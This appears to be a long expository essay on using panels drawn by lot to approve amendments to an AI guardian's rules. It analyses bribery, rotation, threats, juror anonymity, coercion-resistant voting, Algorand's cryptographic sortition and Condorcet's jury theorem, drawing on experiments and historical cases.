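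Secret sharing works better. Each party splits its number into pieces and gives one to every participant, so that any seven of ten, say, can reconstruct the number if its owner doesn't reveal it. However, seven colluding parties could calculate the result early and learn the members' names, while four that refuse to cooperate could block the recovery of a missing number. Another remedy is to pass the total through a calculation that is deliberately slow, even on the fastest computers, but quick to check. If the calculation takes an hour and the parties have ten minutes to reveal their numbers, the last party must decide whether to reveal its number before it can know the result.

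A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at fixed times, is simpler for the organisers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that issues a number every minute. The organisers publish the register's fingerprint and the program, and announce that they will use the beacon's number for noon the following Friday. A clerk who repeats the draw then gets the same panel every time, which removes the danger that worried the European Commission in Bulgaria.

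Users of a beacon must trust its operator not to learn or choose the number in advance. For a guardian, that would mean trusting one government agency. It would be safer to combine the beacon's number with numbers from several other parties, or to use a beacon that organisations in different countries run jointly through secret sharing. If anyone can repeat the draw, attackers can also learn who is on the panel as soon as it is finished, unless cryptography lets only the selected members see that they were chosen.

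## Does frequent rotation reduce bribery, and how short should terms be?

In laboratory experiments, officials do fewer corrupt favours when they deal with a different person each time. Rotation helps less against an attacker who can make one large payment, or whose organisation lasts longer than any term. Every new panel also gives a patient attacker another chance to find one that will take a bribe. Members who cast the final vote should probably serve for days or weeks, and a second panel should have to confirm any change.

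### Why bribery depends on trust

Courts don't enforce bribes, so a briber can't sue a member who takes the money and votes the other way, and a member can't sue a briber who never pays. They have to trust each other, which is easier if they expect to deal again. If a firm plans to pay a member of a permanent board $10,000 a year for ten years, the member gives up $90,000 by cheating after the first payment. A panel member who serves for only one vote gives up no future payments by cheating, so the firm has less reason to offer a bribe.

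This argument could still be wrong in practice. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, pointed out that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, although a city and an Olympic official have no further dealings after the vote. In experiments, people often repaid the trust of anonymous strangers. In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in sensitive jobs, but Abbink knew of no study showing that this would reduce bribery, so he tested it. He published the results in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

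### Abbink's experiment

The players were mostly students at the University of Bonn, half acting as firms and half as officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, even if the official refused. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered.

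The official then chose between two options. Option X gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. Option Y gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other players in the session, 48 in total. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that the firm and the official would both be expelled and lose everything they had earned.

A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and choose X, and a firm that expected this would offer nothing. But if the firm offered 6 talers and the official accepted and chose Y, each ended the round with 48 talers instead of 36. This required the firm to trust the official to choose Y after taking the bribe.

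In an earlier experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, Abbink kept the same firm and official paired for all 30 rounds. To imitate rotation, he now had the computer match players at random every round without telling them who their partner was.

| | Same partner throughout | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose Y | 43.3% | 14.3% |
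| Average earnings per player per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Rotation reduced the average bribe by 44 percent and harmful decisions by 67 percent. Officials refused bribes about as often as before, but those who took one returned the favour less often. Firms were also less able to reward them. On average, a firm offered 3.43 talers more after a Y than after an X when its partner was fixed, but 1.20 talers more when partners changed.

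The effect would be even larger on a panel, where an attacker needs several corrupt members at once. If each of nine members independently behaved like an official with a fixed partner, the chance of a corrupt majority would be 34 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent if they behaved like officials whose partners changed. These figures are only illustrative, because the players earned about 18 euros each on average and nobody was trying to buy control of a powerful AI.

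Abbink's experiment also does not show how long terms should be. He compared changing partners every round with keeping the same partner for 30 rounds, and tested nothing in between. When partners changed, the computer drew them from groups of only three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official about every third round without knowing it. Bribery still fell, so the players did not need to be strangers as long as they could not recognise each other. An attacker who knows panel members' names could resume a relationship with a returning member, so people who have served should probably not be eligible again soon.

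### Replications with different results

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) compared fixed and changing partners in both countries. In each country, officials who had accepted a bribe returned the favour less often when their partners changed. German players acting as firms seem to have expected this, because they offered fewer and smaller bribes. For Chinese players in that role, the change was not statistically significant.

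Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe, so firms did not risk paying for nothing. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. According to the journal version, *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, the firms' behaviour fits a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make costly mistakes less often than minor ones.

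In all three experiments, rotation reduced the harm from bribery, but it did not always reduce the number of bribes offered. A designer should therefore expect attackers to keep approaching members of short-lived panels, and should give those members an easy way to report these approaches.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

According to Abbink, field evidence is hard to obtain because nobody can measure corruption reliably before and after a reform, and because governments usually introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway.

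Some customs services move officers between offices at regular intervals to reduce corruption. U4's *Efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption in the customs sector* cites estimates that corruption costs some developing countries 30 percent or more of their customs revenue. But an officer who moves to another port keeps the same career, and a smuggling network with people in both ports can stay in contact. A panel member drawn by lot leaves the job altogether when the term ends, so we could learn little about panel members even from good evidence about customs officers.

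Florence's government is a closer comparison to an amendment body, since its highest offices changed hands every two to four months. The Medici still gained control of those offices because the family and its trusted officials stayed while the office-holders changed.

### Attackers who do not need a relationship

Rotation raises an attacker's costs most when they need repeated favours. A building firm that wants permits every year has to find and bribe a new official each time the old one leaves. But an attacker who wants a single amendment to a guardian's rules may need to buy votes only once. If that amendment also lowers the share of votes required for later ones, those become cheaper to buy.

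A single large bribe still requires trust, but an attacker can manage without a long relationship by paying half in advance or leaving the money with an intermediary both sides trust. A secret ballot makes this harder, unless the attacker promises to pay every member if the amendment passes.

An attacker can also rely on a reputation for paying. If a firm is known to have rewarded members of the last ten panels, members of the eleventh have some reason to believe its promises, although they have never dealt with it. Former members can vouch for the firm, and rotation produces more of them every month. Members likewise have some reason to believe threats from a group known to carry them out.

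A pool's reputation can also affect how often its members are offered bribes. In an international experiment described in the University of Cologne's *Biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption*, players decided whether to bribe an official from each of 18 countries. They made more offers when the official's country was widely thought to be corrupt. An official from India received an offer nearly twice as often as one from Canada. The players had never dealt with these officials, so they relied on beliefs about the country. Similarly, a scandal on one panel could lead attackers to think the next panel is worth approaching, even though its members are different people.

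Rotating panel members does not limit the influence of advisers, clerks and lobbyists, who can build relationships over many terms. An attacker may find it easier to bribe an adviser who briefs every panel than to bribe members of each new panel.

### The problem of repeated chances

Suppose a new panel takes over every month, and there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker could buy enough votes on any given panel to pass an amendment. Over ten years, there are 120 panels. The chance that the attacker could buy none of them is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 percent, so an attacker who can wait that long has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one panel to buy.

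This calculation assumes that the panels are independent and that the attacker can recognise a capturable panel without risk. An attacker who has to make offers to find out may be caught first. If each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance of an arrest that ends the plot, the chance of success before arrest is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent, even if the attacker could keep trying indefinitely. Rewarding members who report offers therefore protects later panels too.

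Shorter terms can make the problem worse because they give an attacker more panels to try. If panels served for a year, the attacker would face only ten in a decade. With the same 1 percent chance for each, the risk of at least one capturable panel would be about 10 percent. A panel that serves for a year is easier to reach, so its chance of being capturable would be higher, but that chance would have to reach about 11 percent before yearly panels were as risky as monthly ones. If an attacker needs six months to win a member's trust, cutting terms from three months to one might add little protection while tripling the number of panels.

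A designer can avoid much of this by limiting how often anyone can vote on an amendment. If the amendment body draws a panel only once a year, for a few weeks, the attacker gets ten chances in a decade and little time to use each one. However, an honest repair to a faulty rule may then have to wait up to a year, unless there is a separate emergency procedure.

### Requiring a second panel

Requiring two panels to approve every amendment helps much more. If each panel has a 1 percent chance of being capturable in a given month and the two are independent, both are capturable in one month in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Over 120 months, the attacker's chance of finding such a month is about 1.2 percent, compared with 70 percent with a single panel.

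This result depends mostly on the assumption that the two panels are independent. Suppose that in half of the cases where a panel is capturable, the cause affects both panels, as a corrupt adviser, a misleading briefing or a wave of public anger might. The chance that both are capturable in the same month is then about 0.5 percent, and the attacker's chance of success over ten years rises to about 45 percent.

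Drawing both panels from the same pool creates a similar problem, because a corrupted pool weakens both panels even if the two draws are fair and separate. If two panels of 101 members are drawn from a pool that is 40 percent corrupt, each has about a 2.1 percent chance of a corrupt majority, and the chance that both have one in the same month at least once in ten years is about 5 percent. If the corrupt share rises to 45 percent, each panel's chance is 15.6 percent, and the ten-year figure is about 95 percent.

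The second panel should therefore be designed to be independent of the first. It could come from a different pool, hear from different advisers and sit several months later, when a wave of anger may have passed. Its members should be drawn only after the first panel has voted, so that the attacker can't start on them early, and they should decide separately. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals, both when offering bribes and when taking them. This is a reason not to rely on the "four eyes principle", the idea that a second person in the room keeps the first one honest.

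A second panel also makes blocking easier, because an attacker who wants to keep a loophole open needs to capture only one of the two. If each panel has a 1 percent chance of being capturable, the attacker has about a 2 percent chance of being able to block a particular repair, though its supporters can propose it again.

### How long should members serve?

Short terms reduce exposure time, but members need time to learn. Writers on sortition disagree about where to set the balance.

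*Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) argues for short service. It responds to a proposal by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright to replace one chamber of a legislature with citizens chosen by lot, who would serve for five years, or for two years with an option to renew. Owen and Smith object that no earlier body chosen by lot has held significant public power without regular rotation. They think a small membership, long terms and specialised roles invite bribery, especially of committee chairs. Citizens chosen by lot would also face lobbyists without the party oversight that elected politicians have.

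Their alternative borrows from the Athenian courts. A pool of 6,000 citizens would be replaced every one to two years. For each round of work, a lottery would summon some of them, divide them into assemblies of 150 to 300, and assign each assembly to an issue. Another lottery would choose the facilitators. Members could not serve in two consecutive sessions, and no assembly would need more than about 25 days of meetings.

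If six assemblies of 200 were waiting to be assigned issues, an attacker interested in one amendment would have to prepare to bribe or coerce 1,200 people. As in the Athenian courts, this works only if there are enough other issues for the remaining assemblies to decide.

The period over which an assembly meets matters as much as the number of meeting days. Owen and Smith note that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly met for 11 weekends spread over 16 months, which gave anyone who wanted to influence its members more than a year to do so. An assembly that met for 25 consecutive working days would finish in five weeks. Citizens' assemblies have attracted little outside pressure so far, but this may be because, as Owen and Smith admit, they have had little power. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how much pressure would fall on a body that could rewrite a guardian's rules.

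Owen and Smith also want to limit their assemblies to judging proposals that come from elsewhere, rather than setting their own agenda. Setting an agenda takes longer than accepting or rejecting a published text. It also rewards alliances and gives outsiders more to lobby for.

Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, accepts that no single panel can have both short terms and experienced members, so he divides the work among several bodies. Small groups of volunteers, about a dozen people each, would draft bills. Review Panels of about 150 people, serving overlapping terms of perhaps three years, would hold hearings and revise the drafts. A Policy Jury of at least 400 people would then hear arguments for and against one bill and decide it by secret ballot, without discussing it. Most participants would serve for no more than a week.

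| Body | Length of service | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Athenian jury | one day | decides one case or several small ones |
| Bouricius's Policy Jury | about a week at most | accepts or rejects one bill |
| Owen and Smith's assembly | up to about 25 days of meetings | judges proposals on one issue |
| Bouricius's Review Panel | about three years | revises bills but cannot pass them |
| Gastil and Wright's chamber | two or five years | sets its agenda and votes on laws |

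Some writers still prefer long terms for the people who make the final decision. *Ensuring Fair Value* describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's system of single-issue legislatures, whose members would serve for three years, with a third of the seats changing hands every year. The overlap lets experienced members teach new ones, but it also lets a corrupt member introduce newcomers to the briber. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) warns that existing designs for bodies chosen by lot risk becoming as insular and corrupt as elected legislatures. It proposes large, short-term juries that choose between options put forward by elected politicians.

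For a guardian's amendment body, Bouricius's division of labour seems the better starting point, because the people exposed to attackers the longest don't cast the final vote. An attacker would have up to three years to bribe or coerce members of a Review Panel, but could not pass an amendment by capturing it. The attacker could still use the panel to slip a harmful clause into a long technical text, and a jury that hears arguments for only a few days might not notice. They could also bribe the panel to hold back a repair indefinitely.

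Two changes would reduce these risks. Every final text could stay public for several months before the jury is drawn, so that outside experts have time to find hidden clauses. If a Review Panel misses a fixed deadline for acting on a proposal, the original draft could go straight to the jury.

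## Does random selection protect members from threats?

Random selection protects members from threats only while nobody outside knows who they are. Even then, an attacker can threaten everyone in the pool at once and has little more to do if they obey. In Athens a committee chosen by lot gave in to a shouting crowd during a single meeting, and in Turin citizens called as jurors declined to serve. Secret ballots help, as do lotteries in which only the winners learn that they have won. Neither stops an attacker who threatens to punish everyone if the vote goes the wrong way.

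### Why threats can be cheaper than bribes

Colombian judges and officials who worked against the drug trade often received the message "Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead?) in their first week in office. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this mix of bribe and threat. Without a threat, an official would have to be paid an amount c to do a corrupt favour, because of conscience and the risk of being caught. The attacker offers a bribe b and threatens harm p, both measured in money. The official gives in if b is at least c − p, so each dollar of threatened harm reduces the bribe needed by a dollar. If a panel member would need $10,000 to overcome their reluctance, and would pay $9,000 to escape the threatened harm, a bribe of $1,000 is enough.

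The attacker pays the bribe only when the official accepts and has to carry out the threat only when the official refuses. If a share γ of officials can be corrupted, the expected cost for each official is

γ × (cost of the bribe) + (1 − γ) × (cost of the punishment).

The second term shrinks as more officials give in. Suppose the costs of bribes and threats each rise with the square of the amount, at the same rate. The cheapest mixture is a threat of γ × c and a bribe of (1 − γ) × c. If nine officials in ten can be corrupted, this gives the $9,000 threat and $1,000 bribe above, and the attacker spends a tenth of what bribery alone would cost.

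In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and assassination. Two months later it had killed two of the mayors, and 222 had resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues quote a former guerrilla who called this "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic".

An attacker could threaten a panel drawn by lot by announcing that anyone who votes for a certain amendment will be killed. The warning works on people who have not been drawn yet, so holding the draw late doesn't protect them. A public promise of money to the next panel also reaches unknown members, but the attacker has to pay all of them if the bribe succeeds, whereas a threat takes the most effort when it fails, because the attacker then has to carry it out.

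A large panel can spread the risk of defying an attacker. If he can harm only five people before the police stop him, and all 501 members defy him, each has about a 1 percent chance of being harmed. If only ten defy him, the chance for each is 50 percent. Members who believe that the others will stand firm therefore have less to fear from doing so themselves, which is a reason to let them meet. The mayors would have been safer if all of them had refused, but each could see colleagues resigning.

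Rotation makes protection more expensive. Guarding a board of nine all year takes 468 person-weeks, and guarding a panel of 501 for one week takes 501, so protection during service takes about the same effort. But if a new panel serves every year, after ten years there are 5,010 former members whom an attacker could still punish, and no state is likely to guard them all for life.

Dal Bó and colleagues also found that threats lower the quality of officials, because able people with other options stay out of public life. A lottery removes the need to apply, but threats could still lead able people to decline when they are selected.

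### How a crowd frightened a committee chosen by lot

Athens' Council was chosen by lot, and a section of it, the prytanes, presided over meetings of the Assembly. In 406 BC the prytanes had to decide whether the Assembly could hold a single vote on executing all the generals from the battle of Arginusae. The generals had won but had failed to rescue shipwrecked sailors, which they blamed on a storm.

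Xenophon's *Hellenica* reports bribery and intimidation. The generals' enemies bribed Callixeinus to accuse them in the Council, and brought people dressed in mourning to the Assembly to pose as relatives of the dead. Callixeinus proposed a single vote, with one urn for guilty and another for not guilty, so bystanders could probably see how each man voted. When some citizens challenged the proposal as unlawful, another speaker moved that they be judged by the same vote as the generals, and they withdrew their challenge.

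Some of the prytanes then refused to put the proposal to a vote. Callixeinus threatened them with the same charge, and the crowd shouted for them to be summoned to court. All gave way except Socrates, who said he would act only according to the law. The Assembly condemned eight generals and executed the six who were in Athens. The Athenians soon regretted it and brought complaints against the men who had misled them, including Callixeinus.

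The lottery that had chosen the prytanes did not protect them, because the threat came during the meeting, from people who could see them. Their identities could not have been kept secret, because they had to preside in public. Socrates' refusal did not stop the vote, because the others could proceed without him. A rule requiring all the prytanes to agree would have let him stop it, but it would also have let an attacker stop any vote by frightening one man.

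Xenophon, who admired Socrates, records no punishment for Socrates' refusal. The other prytanes may have given in to a threat that the crowd would never have carried out.

### The jurors of Turin

In Turin, threats kept people from serving as lay judges, citizens drawn by lot who decide a case together with professional judges. In May 1976 a court there began to try 46 people accused of belonging to the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group. Italian law required six lay judges, and Hof's *Der Prozess gegen den „historischen Kern" der Brigate Rosse in Turin* describes how the trial nearly collapsed for lack of them.

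The defendants refused to recognise the court and threatened to have any lawyer who defended them killed. In June the Red Brigades shot Francesco Coco, the chief prosecutor of Genoa. The court could not find enough lawyers or lay judges, and postponed the trial to 3 May 1977. Five days before that date, the group killed Fulvio Croce, the 76-year-old head of the Turin bar, who had been looking for a way to continue the trial. Many of the citizens called to serve reported sick and only four agreed to serve, so the judge postponed the trial indefinitely.

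The delay helped the defendants because the law limited how long the state could hold them before a verdict. The government had to issue a decree that allowed longer detention when a trial stalled for lack of lay judges or lawyers. An attacker who wants to keep an AI guardian's rules unchanged could use the same method, because the old rules remain in force if so many people refuse to serve that the panel can't meet.

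When the court tried again on 9 March 1978, 14 citizens and 19 lawyers appeared. The government had raised lay judges' pay, called up more of them, and allowed substitutes for those who failed to come. Trade unions and the Communist Party had campaigned for the trial and collected over 150,000 signatures. The murder of a respected Turin journalist, Carlo Casalegno, had turned public opinion strongly against the Red Brigades. These changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the turnout.

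Killings continued during the trial. As the court prepared its verdict, gunmen shot a former anti-terrorist police chief on a bus in Genoa, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Brigades strike as Italy awaits trial result*. After deliberating for more than 100 hours, the court still convicted 29 defendants and acquitted 16. Some right-wing politicians had wanted to abolish lay judges or reduce their number, but parliament kept them.

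An amendment body could copy the longer list, the substitutes and the higher pay, but none of these works if the whole pool is frightened and nobody organises support for those who serve. Threats also make refusals more damaging, because the attacker's sympathisers have nothing to fear and will take the seats that others decline. In Turin the replacements seem to have been braver than average, but a designer can't count on that.

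### Northern Ireland's courts without juries

The authorities in Northern Ireland responded to the danger of intimidation by replacing the jury of twelve randomly drawn citizens with a single judge in trials of people suspected of terrorist offences. Special courts have held these trials since 1973, on the recommendation of a commission led by the judge Lord Diplock, according to a legal analysis that SIM (1983), a Dutch human rights institute, published for Amnesty International.

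The present version, under a 2007 law, is much narrower. The director of public prosecutions decides case by case whether to dispense with a jury. The judge must give reasons for a conviction, and a convicted person can appeal without asking permission. Twelve such trials took place in 2023, or 0.8 percent of Crown Court cases, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025). The provisions were meant to be temporary and expire every two years unless Parliament extends them. In 2025 it extended them for the ninth time, until 31 July 2027.

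Nobody can easily show whether the measure is still needed. Of 17 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation, nine supported or accepted an extension and three objected. Judges reported no intimidation of juries or witnesses in the previous two years. Objectors replied that there is little evidence because the cases in which juries would be intimidated have no juries. Supporters pointed to other signs of paramilitary power, such as the 212 households that officials accepted as homeless because of paramilitary intimidation in 2022–23.

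Supporters also argued that a judge protects defendants from biased jurors, a benefit unrelated to threats. But in his *Response to Non-Jury Trials Consultation* (2024), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation complained of long delays in non-jury cases that he believed no judge would tolerate with a jury waiting. He refused to support an extension unless the government dealt with the problem.

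An emergency rule of this kind would be dangerous for a guardian. Suppose officials could replace a threatened panel with a committee of three trusted judges. An attacker who had corrupted two of the judges would have a reason to threaten the panel, since that would move the decision to people he controlled. A safer rule would require a new panel to be drawn and leave the guardian's existing rules in force until that panel could vote.

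### Hiding the names

Another response is to keep the jury but conceal who is on it. The US trials of John Gotti, head of New York's Gambino crime family, show why courts do this and how it can fail. In 1987 a federal jury acquitted him of racketeering. One juror, George Pape, had concealed his friendship with a man with ties to Gotti's organisation, and sold his vote through that man for $60,000. A federal conviction requires a unanimous jury, so Pape could prevent one on his own. Pape was convicted in 1992.

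Gotti's 1992 jury was anonymous and kept in isolation, and it convicted him. But prosecutors also had secret recordings and his deputy's testimony, so the conviction doesn't show that anonymity made the difference. Anonymity would not have stopped Pape, who let the attacker know that his vote was for sale, and might have protected him, because outsiders who don't know a juror's name can't investigate his friends.

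American courts generally allow an anonymous jury only if there is strong reason to think that jurors need protection, and the judge must take steps to limit the harm to the defendant. The worry is that jurors who have to hide from a defendant will assume he is dangerous. A mock-trial experiment with students, published in 1998 by the psychologists Hazelwood and Brigham, gave some support to this worry, as anonymous juries convicted more often than named ones when the evidence was strong. Some respondents to the Northern Ireland consultation had the same concern about juror protection generally. They also doubted that screening jurors from view or moving a trial would work in a place so small that somebody would probably recognise a juror.

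Colombia and Peru hid judges' identities instead. By one count, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats by the end of the 1980s. Court employees who went on strike in 1989 asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars, not higher pay. From 1991, Colombia tried drug and terrorism cases before "faceless" judges, who sat behind one-way glass and spoke through devices that distorted their voices. Peru introduced similar courts in 1992 and abandoned them in 1997. Colombia abandoned its own in 1999.

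Defendants tried by faceless judges couldn't tell whether the judge was a personal enemy or had been involved in the case before, so they could not object. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Peru partly for this reason. Court staff also knew who the judges were, and the same few judges heard case after case, which gave attackers time to identify them.

A panel drawn by lot for one vote has an advantage over both the faceless judges and a permanent board, because people have less time to work out who the members are. Those affected by its decision still could not check the members for conflicts of interest. An independent office could do so in secret, but its staff would know the names and become targets themselves. A separate problem is how anonymous members could be answerable to the public.

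### Why a voter must be unable to prove how he voted

If an attacker can't find out who defied him, he can't punish only those who did. Suppose he threatens a panel of 501 members and can harm five of them. If voting is open, he can pick members who defied him, so a member can avoid harm by obeying. If the ballot is secret, he has to choose victims blindly, so obeying doesn't make a member safer, provided his reaction doesn't depend on the result of the vote.

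This protection fails if a member can prove how he voted, because an attacker can then demand proof and punish anyone who doesn't supply it. Cryptographers therefore require a voting system to be receipt-free, which means that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. The bronze discs of the Athenian courts had this property as long as the juror kept his fingers over the ends. A ballot loses it if the member can film his vote with a phone.

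Electronic voting makes the problem harder because voters also want to check that the system counted their votes. If the system publishes encrypted ballots so that voters can find their own, an attacker can prepare an encrypted ballot, order a member to submit it, and look for it on the public list. He can also demand the member's secret key, the code that authorises a vote, and vote in the member's place.

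Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2002), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, set a stricter standard that covers such demands. An attacker may order people to vote a certain way, to abstain, or to hand over their secret keys. A system is coercion-resistant if the attacker can't feasibly tell whether people obeyed.

One voting scheme protects voters from threats by letting them hand over a false credential when an attacker demands the real one. Each voter receives a secret credential during registration and can make a false one that looks the same. The attacker can vote with the false credential and see the ballot appear on the public list, but during the count the system removes ballots with false credentials without revealing which ones they were. The voter casts the real vote at another moment. The method fails if the attacker watches the voter the whole time or was present at registration,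 so members of an amendment body would need a private place to register and at least a few minutes alone to vote.

The standard covers forced abstention because nobody can see who has voted. It would not have solved the problem in Turin, where lay judges had to appear in a courtroom.

On a small panel, the published count can also reveal how members voted, even if cryptography keeps each ballot secret. If an attacker orders a panel of nine to vote yes and the result is 9–0 against, he knows that all nine defied him. He learns less from a 5–4 result against, which shows only that five of them did. Publishing only whether the amendment passed would conceal more, but outsiders would find it harder to notice errors in the count, so the system would need a proof of the result that doesn't disclose the totals.

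### Members who stay hidden until they vote

Secret ballots hide how people vote, and some computer networks also hide who the voters are until they have voted. The blockchain Algorand uses small random committees to decide which block of transactions to add next. Its design paper, *Algorand* (2016), assumes an adaptive attacker who can't corrupt a third of all users but could easily corrupt an entire committee if he knew its members. Algorand therefore lets each user find out privately whether he has been selected, a method called cryptographic sortition.

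Everyone starts from the same public random number, which can come from the kind of checkable draw described earlier. Each user combines it with their own secret key in a calculation called a verifiable random function, which produces a number nobody else can predict and a proof that others can check later. Suppose the network has a million users and wants about 2,000 on the committee. Each user's number falls between 0 and 1, and anyone whose number is below 0.002 is a member. Nobody else knows this until the member sends out a vote with the proof attached, and by then an attacker is too late to change the vote.

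The next step of the decision uses a new committee, so an attacker who corrupts members after they have voted gains nothing. The design's term for this is player replaceability. Likewise, a user who proposes a block is not needed afterwards.

Algorand weights its lottery by money rather than by person, because anyone could open thousands of accounts. According to *IRS* (2023), a proposal for rewarding users, each account gets entries in proportion to its balance. An amendment body would instead need a register with one entry for each person.

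The committee has to be large enough that chance rarely gives the attacker too many members. In a version published in 2017, Algorand's designers assumed that honest users hold at least 80 percent of the money. They set the expected size at 2,000 for an ordinary step and required more than 68.5 percent of that number, or 1,370 votes, to approve anything. Two things can go wrong:

1. Too few honest members may be selected to reach 1,370 votes. The expected number is 1,600, and it typically varies by about 40 (the standard deviation). A shortfall of 230 is almost six times as large.
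2. The attacker may get two conflicting blocks approved. He splits the honest members between them by delaying messages, while his own members vote for both. Each block then gets 800 honest votes and 400 corrupt ones, or 1,200 in total. This typically varies by about 28, so the 170 votes that are missing are again about six times as large.

The designers put the combined chance of failure at about five in a billion for each step. For the final confirmation of a block, the expected committee size is 10,000 and the threshold is 74 percent.

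The panel size needed for safety depends heavily on how many corrupt members it takes to cause harm. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculated committee sizes for a pool that is 25 percent corrupt and a failure chance of about one in a million. Each committee needs more than 600 members if corrupt members can do damage with a third of the seats, but only 80 if they need half. An amendment body with a two-thirds rule can be blocked by about a third of its members, so it would need a panel of over 600 to be equally safe from obstruction.

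Hidden selection doesn't prevent obstruction by members who are already corrupt. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) shows how a group of malicious participants can block approval of a proposed block by boycotting it. The simulated network was tiny, with an expected committee of three.

*YOSO*, by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, extended the idea from voting to any joint calculation on secret data. In its "You Only Speak Once" model, each task goes to a machine that sends one message and then has no further role. Many calculations need a later machine to receive secret information from an earlier one. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* explains that the earlier machine sends it over a special channel that hides the recipient's identity, even from the sender. Such calculations are still slow, and *SCALES*, which proposes a more efficient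 variant, describes the original approach as too inefficient for practical use. A plain yes-or-no vote like Algorand's is far more efficient.

### Where people differ from computers

A private lottery hides members who want to stay hidden, but a member who wants a bribe can show the attacker proof of selection before voting. That proof is more convincing than anything a corrupt juror could offer. In *Blockene* (2020), a blockchain that runs partly on mobile phones, users can work out ten blocks ahead that they will serve, and the security proof assumes that the attacker can't corrupt anyone new in that time. But if an attacker advertised a reward for proof of selection, members could come to him within minutes.

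An attacker can go from person to person and demand to see their results, because the calculation gives each person only one possible number and even people who were not selected can prove that they were not. With a panel of 501 drawn from 100,000 people, he would have to question about 200 people to find one member, which would be hard to keep secret. In a pool of 3,000 engineers, he would have to question about six. Juels and colleagues protect voters by giving them a way to lie, whereas Algorand needs proofs that nobody can fake. A lottery for an amendment body would need both properties, so designing one is harder than copying Algorand. Its proof would have to convince the officials who count the votes but not an attacker.

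Algorand also publishes the proof of selection along with the vote. This is harmless for a computer that has finished its task, but a person whose name becomes public after voting can be killed in revenge, which would frighten the next panel. The names, or at least the votes, would have to stay secret permanently. Some cryptographic proofs can show that a ballot came from someone on the list of selected members without showing who.

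Members who must stay hidden even from each other can hardly deliberate. If they meet, each learns what the others look like, and one informer can expose them all. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the names, a group of 50 keeps its secret about 61 percent of the time, and a group of 501 less than 1 percent of the time. Members could instead write to each other under false names, but unless the system limited each of them to a single identity, one corrupt member could flood the discussion with messages that seemed to come from many people.

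A jury that only listens and votes, as in Athens or in Bouricius's proposal, would lose less. Its members could watch the arguments at home, along with millions of others, and vote without meeting, though they would lose the reassurance of hearing other members promise to stand firm. A middle course, modeled on You Only Speak Once, would have one hidden group submit questions and disband, experts answer the questions in public, and a second hidden group vote on the amendment. Anyone who identified a member of the first group would learn nothing about who was in the second.

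None of these methods stops collective punishment. An attacker can announce that if the amendment passes, he will bomb the city where the panel sits or kill a group of hostages. He needs to know only the result, not who the members are or how they voted, and the result of a vote on a guardian's rules can't be kept secret for long.

A large panel offers some resistance to threats if its members think mainly of their own safety. On a panel of 501 whose members are equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the outcome less than 4 percent of the time, so a member gains little personal safety by voting against conscience. But members who care about the hostages will multiply that small chance by every life at risk, and they may give in for good reasons. The method of choosing the panel can't prevent such an attack, though police and armies might.

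## Can a short-lived panel drawn by lot judge changes to a guardian's rules?

A panel drawn by lot can probably answer a narrow yes-or-no question after hearing both sides, but it would struggle to write a guardian's rules or to weigh a complicated package of changes. Its members start with little knowledge, have only days or weeks to learn, and depend on whoever briefs them. Isolating them from bribers, as Venice did with its electors, makes them more dependent because they can't ask anyone else. An attacker who can't bribe or coerce a majority of a 501-member panel may try to influence the few people who write its briefing papers.

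An amendment might raise the limit on AI training from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. To judge it, panel members would need a view on how fast better algorithms are reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model, and on whether inspectors could still find secret training runs. A bus driver who joined the panel on Monday and voted on Friday would have to rely on what experts told her. A panel of engineers would know more, but many of them might work for companies that want the higher limit.

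### When a crowd of beginners gets it right

The usual argument for trusting a large panel of amateurs is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

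The binomial formula for corrupt majorities also gives the chance that a majority judges correctly, if p is now the chance that each member does. If each member is right 55 percent of the time, a nine-member panel deciding by majority is right 62 percent of the time and a 501-member panel is right 98.8 percent of the time. The 501 amateurs do better than a panel of three experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, which reaches the correct decision about 90 percent of the time.

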